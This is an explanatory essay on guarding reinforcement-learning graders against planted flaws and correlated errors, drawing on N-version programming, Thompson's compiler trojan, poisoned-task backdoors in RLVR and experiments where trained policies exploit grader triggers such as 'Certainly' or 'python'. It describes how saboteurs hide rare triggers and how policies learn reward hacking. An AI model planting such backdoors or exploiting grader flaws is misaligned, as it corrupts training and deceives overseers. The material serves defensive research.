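A recent repair to one Ethereum client shows how an honest mistake can behave like a planted flaw. According to COINTURK's *Ethereum istemcisinde Gloas çatalını etkileyen açık için yama yayımlandı*, a Turkish news report, the client kept validators' public keys in a shared store and assumed that every branch of the chain would produce the same list of validators. An attacker could have broken that assumption around a planned upgrade with three well-timed deposits, a penalty against a validator and a side branch. Affected computers would then have rejected valid signatures and might have split off from the network. The developers thought this combination was unlikely to arise by accident, so random testing would probably have missed the flaw. They fixed it before the upgrade, and it caused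 no failure in service. The report adds that nobody had confirmed whether other clients had a similar problem. If they did, having different teams write the clients would not limit the damage.

### Earlier defences against malicious code

The idea of using N-version programming against sabotage is almost as old as the dispute about independence. In 1988, Avizienis and Mark Joseph, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, proposed that fault-tolerance techniques could deal with computer viruses. Joseph's dissertation, *Architectural issues in fault-tolerant, secure computing systems*, classifies many security threats as faults and errors, so that a designer can treat an attack like any other malfunction.

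Avizienis calls malicious code a "deliberate design fault" and gives three reasons why N-version software can tolerate it. If separate people design, write and maintain the versions, a single planted flaw is detectable, and slipping identical flaws into most versions is hard. If a saboteur leaves out a required function, the other versions still perform it. And if a version stalls on purpose, a time limit keeps it from delaying the others.

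All three reasons apply to graders. For example, a grader that never checks whether the box is empty will disagree with one that does. The word "maintain" matters too, because a builder who delivers an honest first version can plant a flaw in a later repair. Rerunning the comparison after each repair helps against sabotage as well as accidental mistakes. Avizienis also recommends that separate teams do the repairs when two versions have related faults.

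The defence covers only what the comparator compares. A virus spreads by writing to files, so versions could give matching outputs while one of them infects the system. Comparing every file access would catch this, but the versions would have to access files in the same order, which would push them towards the same algorithm. A grader is easier to confine. It should output only a verdict and a few intermediate results, so the sealed environment can forbid it to change any files.

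Reading a program's source code does not always reveal a planted flaw either. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that detects when it is translating the Unix login program and adds a secret way in. It also detects when it is translating the compiler's own source code and adds both tricks to the new copy. The saboteur can then delete the tricks from the source code, and the compiler will keep reproducing them. UT Dallas' *Malware Intro*, a set of lecture slides, credits the idea to Karger and Schell, who suggested it in the 1970s.

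In 2005 David A. Wheeler published a defence called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose a team has a compiler A and what is claimed to be its source code.

1. The team translates A's source code with the unrelated compiler, which gives a program B. B should behave as A does, although its machine code will look different, because another compiler produced it.
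2. The team translates the same source code again, this time with B, which gives a program C.
3. If A is honest and was the product of translating its own source code, C should match A exactly, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's trick, C will differ, unless the unrelated compiler or its surroundings contain the same trick.

Diverse double-compiling works like a comparison of two graders. The second compiler does not have to be better than the first, or even free of flaws, as long as it does not share the planted one. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a compiler that writes the date into its output, so someone has to investigate it. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code, so the method cannot catch a flaw in the source code itself.

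Most maths graders are Python scripts, so few of their builders need to worry about Thompson's exact attack. But a script runs on an interpreter, packages and a machine image that its builder did not write. If two graders run in the same image, whoever prepared it could corrupt both. Building the image twice from different sources, or at least running each grader in its own image, removes that ability.

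### Triggers too rare for a sample

The best hiding place for a planted flaw is an input that the comparison never includes. If one answer in a million triggers the flaw, the chance that a sample of 10,000 answers contains a trigger is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about three million answers. A whole training run may not be much smaller. A run that goes through 17,000 questions ten times, with eight answers to each question every time, produces 1.36 million answers.

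| Share of answers that trigger the flaw | Chance of a trigger in 10,000 answers | Chance of a trigger in 1.36 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 74% |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1% | 13% |

A flaw that acts on one answer in 100,000 would therefore usually pass the comparison before training and then almost certainly reward something during training. The solution is to have the second version grade every answer during training too. Any wrong reward from a planted flaw would then produce a disagreement, unless the honest version is wrong too. If the trigger never appears in a run, the flaw gives no wrong rewards and doesn't affect what the policy learns.

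Comparing only some of the training answers is much weaker. If the second version grades one answer in a hundred, the flaw will on average act a hundred times before the comparator checks an answer that triggers it. The share of triggering answers will also change in the meantime, because the policy learns from each reward. If a wrong answer is the only one in its group of eight to earn a reward, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size, so a rare trigger can become common. Littlewood and Strigini describe something similar in security, where intruders may exploit a hole intensively once they have discovered it.

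Someone also has to review the disagreements during the run. A saboteur can make this harder by adding many harmless ones, for example by rounding in a way that no sensible reading of the specification supports. Grouping disagreements by cause helps, but investigators should not dismiss a group after reading a few cases if its verdicts look odd in different ways.

A flaw that depends only on the question is easier to find than one that depends on the answer, because the team usually has the full list of questions before training but cannot list every answer the policy may write. Each version can grade the reference answer and one known wrong answer to every question. For 17,000 questions, this takes 34,000 verdicts per version and catches any flaw that always misjudges particular questions.

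The team can also look for planted flaws in the code itself. A tool can record which lines of each grader ran during the comparison, and a person can read the lines that didn't. A rule triggered by a secret phrase would stand out, because ordinary answers never run the line that carries it out. However, a saboteur can hide a flaw in a line that runs on every answer, for example by making a text pattern slightly too permissive.

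### Poisoned tasks

Separate builders offer no protection if the saboteur supplies something they share, such as the answer key. Lamport and colleagues described the equivalent problem in ordinary computers. Their method makes all the processors use the same input value, but a faulty input device can still give them all a meaningless one, so important inputs need several devices. Reference answers need more than one source for the same reason.

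The 2026 study *Backdoors in RLVR* shows that even a correct answer key does not rule out a planted flaw. Its attack adds a small number of poisoned tasks to the training data and leaves the grader unchanged. Each poisoned task contains an ordinary question that the grader can check, but is arranged so that the policy tends to earn the reward only when it also produces harmful content. The grader accepts the response because the answer to the ordinary question is correct.

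The researchers added 200 poisoned tasks to datasets of 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming problems, and trained five open models on each. With the attacker's trigger in the prompt, the models produced harmful responses in 60.5% to 76.3% of tests, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained on the clean data. Poisoning hardly changed accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 65.0% on the general benchmarks after poisoned maths training and 64.7% after clean training.

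Adding more graders would not have helped. The answers to the ordinary questions were right and the specification did not cover the rest of the response, so every honest grader would accept the same answers and the comparator would report complete agreement. No count of dishonest builders includes the saboteur, who never wrote a grader.

Tests of the finished model may also miss the problem, because the poisoned models behaved much like the clean ones when the trigger was absent. The remaining option is to guard the tasks themselves by recording who supplied each one, restricting who can add more, and having someone read those whose text asks for anything beyond the question that the grader checks. In these experiments, that person would have had to find 200 tasks among roughly 8,000 to 13,000, which is feasible with a good filter. Finding them becomes harder in larger datasets, since the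 study reports that about 200 poisoned tasks were enough regardless of the dataset's size.

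## Combining several graders during training

When two or more graders score every training answer, the team needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one reward. It can reward an answer when every grader accepts it, when a majority do, or when at least one does. It can average the verdicts, so that an answer that only one of two graders accepts gets half the full reward. Or it can base the reward on one grader and use the others only to log disagreements.

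### The arithmetic of each rule

Suppose that every grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.02. The gap between them, 0.88, is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This cancels any reward that right and wrong answers earn equally and leaves only the gap between their average rewards, $J$. Gupta and Joshi report that, when the grader's errors are random, theory predicts that the model learns at a speed proportional to $J$, learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative. The speed is exactly proportional to $J$ only if GRPO's division by the standard deviation is left out.

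If two graders err independently and both must accept, a wrong answer is accepted with probability $0.02^2$, and a right answer is rejected with probability $1 - 0.9^2$. If one acceptance is enough, these probabilities are $1 - 0.98^2$ and $0.1^2$. The two middle columns of the table assume independent errors. The last column assumes that half of each grader's errors are shared by all the graders and the rest are independent.

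| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$, independent errors | $J$, half the errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 2% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Both of two accept | 0.04% | 19% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Either of two accepts | 3.96% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Majority of three accepts | 0.12% | 2.8% | 0.97 | 0.93 |

If the graders made identical errors, every rule for combining them would give right answers an average reward 0.88 higher than wrong ones. Using the average of two graders' scores as the reward also gives a difference of 0.88, however much their errors overlap, because right answers still average 0.90 and wrong ones 0.02.

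Overlap appears to help the rule that both graders must accept, because they then reject the same right answers instead of different ones. But it also raises the rule's false-positive rate from 0.04% to 1.0%. This increase is hard to see in $J$, which combines the false-positive and false-negative rates.

$J$ also does not account for how many answers are right. Suppose only one answer in eight to a hard question is right. A single grader then gives 13% of its rewards to wrong answers. If the graders' errors are independent, that share is 22% when either of two graders may accept, 0.8% for a majority of three and 0.3% when both of two must accept. However, requiring both to accept rejects the only right answer 19% of the time.

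False positives seem to do more damage than false negatives, even at the same $J$. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which the policy scored 20.8 with a clean reward. When random errors lowered $J$ to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

### A policy that moves towards the errors

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, so a program's failures did not affect which inputs came later. A grader's inputs come from the policy, and training makes any rewarded kind of answer more common. Two graders might both accept a kind of wrong answer that makes up one answer in 100,000 before training. This would have been a rare coincident failure in the 1986 experiment, but training can make such answers a large share of what the policy writes.

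To test the rules, suppose a certain phrase makes a grader accept any wrong answer, and the policy has learned to include the phrase in 90% of its wrong answers. Apart from this flaw, the graders err independently at the rates above.

| Rule | $J$ without the phrase | $J$ if the phrase fools one grader | $J$ if it fools two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, which the phrase fools | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
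| Both of two accept | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| Either of two accepts | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Majority of three accepts | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

If an answer needs approval from only one of two graders, the policy can exploit every flaw in either. This rule initially has a much better $J$ than requiring both to accept, but the advantage disappears once the phrase appears in about 15% of wrong answers. Requiring a majority of three graders protects against a flaw in one grader, but not a flaw that two share.

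The strict rule fails only if every grader has the same flaw, but the policy then has an especially strong incentive to exploit it. A wrong answer that exploits a flaw in both graders always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.81 on average. If the graders reject right answers for a consistent reason, such as a final full stop, the policy can learn to avoid it, and the difference shrinks.

Requiring both graders to accept an output also makes their shared errors harder to notice. An output that only one grader wrongly accepts gets no reward, so training does not reinforce it, and the only false positives still rewarded are those on which the graders agree. The graders may therefore disagree less often while the policy gets worse. If instead one grader sets the reward and the other only records its verdicts, a policy that exploits the first will usually cause more and more disagreements.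 The second grader is useful because training does not optimise against it, but it does not prevent exploitation unless someone reads the log of disagreements and acts on it.

### Planted errors in an exact grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy responds to grader errors. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly, so they could add errors to the grader on purpose and still measure the policy's true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo3 (7 billion), for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then tested each model on 500 new sums, with 16 answers to each.

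| Error in the grader | Accuracy of Qwen3 | Accuracy of OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
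| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the grader rejected half of OLMo3's right answers, the model ended well below the result it reached with an error-free grader. Rejecting a common format did little harm, because the models stopped using it. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, and Qwen3 learned to do the sums in Chinese.

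False positives that the models could trigger were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the grader was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50, so the rewards no longer separated correct sums from nearly correct ones. Accuracy then stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the models began their answers with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The word "python" led to a collapse, because the models learned to write code followed by a made-up output instead of simply inserting the word.

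The difference between these two words suggests that the behaviour that comes with a trigger matters as much as the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain it and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that answer $y$ would get from an exact grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

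is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers trained a separate OLMo3 model for each of about sixty three-word phrases, with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
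|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

In the experiment, rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase that tended to appear in bad answers, caused a collapse in which the model repeated its instructions instead of doing the sum. A less common phrase that also tended to appear in bad answers faded, because correct sums brought more reward. So a rare false positive does not always become common. But even the rarest phrases in the experiment appeared in about 5% of answers, far more often than most errors that two good graders would share. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for errors that appear in one answer in 100,000.

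The effect of a grader's flaws also depends on what the policy tends to write. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, it never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect, but the numeric tolerance did more harm than before. Training collapsed at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, one part in ten thousand, where it reached a plateau. The public grader that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 uses this same tolerance.

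A grader's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm training. When the researchers halved the tolerance region by accepting errors on only one side of the true answer, the grader was more accurate at the start, but training went worse than when it accepted errors on both sides, especially for OLMo3. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

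### What this implies for redundant graders

Egashira and colleagues used one grader at a time, so any lesson for several graders is an inference. In their most relevant experiment, the flaws worked only some of the time. When the "python" flaw worked on 80% of the answers that contained the word, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact grader. The flaws that had caused plateaus also became less harmful as they worked less often.

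This suggests that a second grader can help even if it doesn't catch every use of a trick. If both graders must accept an answer and the second rejects half of those that fool the first, the trick earns reward half the time. However, the flaw in the experiment worked at random, and real graders are deterministic. If the second grader catches the trick only in long answers, the policy can learn to write short ones, and the trick will then work every time. A 50% catch rate before training is therefore weaker protection than the experiment suggests.

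Choosing one of two graders at random for each answer would come closer to the experiment. A trick that works on only one grader would then be rewarded about half the time, whatever the length of the answer. Correct answers would pass 90% of the time, compared with 81% if both graders had to accept. But requiring both to accept would cut the trick's success rate to 2%, so random choice is attractive mainly when false negatives are the bigger problem.

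The result on one-sided errors suggests that the strict rule may not improve training even when it lowers the error rate. Suppose one grader accepts answers up to 10% off in either direction, and another accepts only those up to 10% too high. Requiring both to accept removes half of the first grader's false positives, but the remaining ones are all one-sided, the kind that did more harm in the experiment. Again, the conclusion about training is an inference.

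Egashira and colleagues also alternated between a faulty grader and the exact one. When the faulty grader alone caused a plateau, using the exact grader every tenth step mostly fixed the problem. When it caused a collapse, every tenth step was not enough, but every second step was. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. If a team has an accurate grader that is too slow to use on every answer, using it occasionally may help more than adding a second fast grader with the same faults as the first.

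### Leaky tests that did little harm

Real graders have many small flaws rather than one exploit that works on every problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested how such flaws affect training, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A separate project had generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the grader and five times with only the extra tests. Zhang also used the extra tests to measure every model's accuracy on 292 problems not used in training.

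The models trained with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward but were only 0.20 points less accurate on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set before the experiment as the largest harmless loss. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests at both the start and the end of training, so the policy did not drift towards these leaks. The leaks did not grow in a later 800-step run with two other models either, although for one of them the run would probably have missed a rise of four points.

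These false positives made the rewards faulty. In 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so in those groups only programs that failed the extra tests earned a reward. Zhang also found the characteristic wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models. The leaky tests therefore seem to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made without teaching them new ones.

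The two experiments probably differ because the policy could reuse only one of the exploits on other questions. "Certainly" worked on every sum, so each reward for it encouraged the same behaviour everywhere. A missing test lets particular wrong programs through on one problem, and learning to write them earns no reward on other problems. If this explanation is right, two graders that both miss a test case on a few questions are much less dangerous than two graders that the same formatting trick can fool on every question.

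Zhang's result covers only small models, short programs and short training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports the opposite. After its developers added coding problems whose tests let wrong solutions pass, accuracy on their test set dropped suddenly midway through training.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and found that only 47.57% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as defects in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. If Zhang had required programs to pass both sets of tests, the policy would have lost rewards for roughly as many acceptable programs as wrong ones. Logging the disagreements instead makes it possible to tell the two apart later.

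### Reward-model ensembles

A few years earlier, researchers compared rules for combining reward models, which are language models trained on human preferences to score answers. Reward models grade with numbers instead of verdicts, and a policy trained against one often reaches a point where its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment, so that they could measure true quality. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences, and in some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the data to imitate human disagreement. They then combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest, and the mean with a penalty for disagreement,

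$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With pass/fail verdicts, the lowest score is simply the rule that all must accept. The penalty gives a range of rules in between. If two graders disagree, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so $\lambda = 0$ pays half a reward, $\lambda = 0.5$ pays 0.375, and $\lambda = 2$ pays nothing.

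The lowest score and the penalty both worked better than a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues used the reward models only to pick the best of many answers, these two rules removed the problem entirely, while the mean still failed with the mislabelled data. The mean is vulnerable because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise it. In reinforcement learning, the two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

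Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which varied how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. An ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs was more robust than one whose members shared a run, and both beat a single reward model. But the policies still exploited flaws that all the members shared. For example, summaries became too short when the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded quality. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found that using the lowest score worked worse than using the mean or median, so these studies don't settle which way of combining scores is best.

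They also provide the best evidence for logging disagreements between graders. As training against one reward model went on, its rankings of the policy's answers agreed less with those of the other reward models, and agreement was lowest between models from different pretraining runs. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the one used for training tended to overrate the answers it preferred. A grader used only for monitoring therefore gives a better warning if it has less in common with the grader that sets the reward.

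Later researchers looked for ensembles that need less compute. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some use one shared network with several small scoring parts, and others average the parameters of several reward models into one. Judging by the pretraining results, scoring parts that share most of a network probably share more errors as well.

### Nine judges worth two

A team may prefer a panel of existing language models to a panel of programs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such a panel knows. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the most common choice of 100 people. Kohli calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlate, with an average of $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, and converted this into a number of effective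 votes with a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

At this correlation, the formula gives at most $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, effective votes, however many judges the panel has. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this set and beat the panel on two others. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

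Taking only the best judge from each family did not help. The effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independence, except for one unstable method that closed more on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

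*SynthAVE* (2026) similarly found that 21 judge configurations that labelled products for online shops were worth about 2.6 effective votes. Family mattered more here, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and the panel did beat every individual judge. Neither study used the panel as a reward during training, and rule-based programs may overlap less than models do. The main lesson is that the number of graders is a poor guide to how safe a panel is, since a majority vote of nine may be almost no safer than a majority vote of three.

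### One grader, eight answers

A single grader's errors can also be correlated across answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers, the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite, using 24,998 groups generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By the formula that Kohli used, eight answers with this correlation carry about as much information as 1.70 independent ones. The usual argument that GRPO averages out grader errors assumes that the errors are independent.

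The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and about 0.66 for intervals and other groups of values. Answers to one question tend to have the same form, so a grader that can't parse that form misgrades most of them. Xin notes that shared difficulty could also produce the correlation and does not separate the two causes.

Xin points out that adding graders would not remove this kind of dependence, because it comes from the group of answers. A second grader that can parse intervals would make the errors rarer, but the remaining ones would still tend to occur together. In the extreme case, the first grader rejects every right answer in a group, and the second can correct this only if one grader's acceptance is enough.

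Xin also compared four rule-based graders on these answers by recalculating the advantages. For any two graders, at most 0.83% of groups contained an answer whose advantages had opposite signs. This is far less than the disagreement on artificial rewrites in Xin's earlier audit, because a policy that formats its answers neatly rarely writes the awkward cases. A second rule-based grader may therefore change very little in an ordinary training run. Xin saw larger differences between the rule-based graders and people.

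Xin's human labels suggest another way to combine graders, by choosing one based on the form of the answer. A grader that compares numbers was right on 99.2% of answers that were small numbers. On answers that ended in a full stop, it was right on only 75.0%, while a small model-based grader was right on 86.7%. Choosing the best grader for each form gave 97.1% accuracy on the answers this method covered, which were only 55.6% of the total. Xin picked the graders and measured the result on the same labels, so accuracy on new answers is probably lower.

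### What nobody has tested in training

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against several graders that different builders wrote from the same specification. Egashira and colleagues planted errors in one grader, Zhang compared two sets of tests in separate runs, and the ensemble studies used learned reward models. The choice of whether all, a majority or any one of the graders must accept an answer therefore rests on arithmetic and analogy.

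In the missing experiment, several people and coding agents would each write a grader for a task that also has an exact checker, such as the decimal sums. The researchers would train the same policy under each rule, with several seeds, and use the exact checker only to measure accuracy. The most useful result would be how often the graders are wrong on the same answers at the start and end of training. If that number stays low under the strict rule, the strict rule is safer than calculated above. If it rises while disagreements fall, the policy has learned to exploit the graders' shared errors.

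A second experiment would measure how rare a shared error can be before a policy stops finding it. The researchers could plant the same flaw in two graders, triggered by one answer in 20, 1,000 or 100,000, and train for much longer than 500 steps. Comparing graders before training can't rule out rare coincident failures, and this experiment would show whether those failures are a serious risk or a negligible one.
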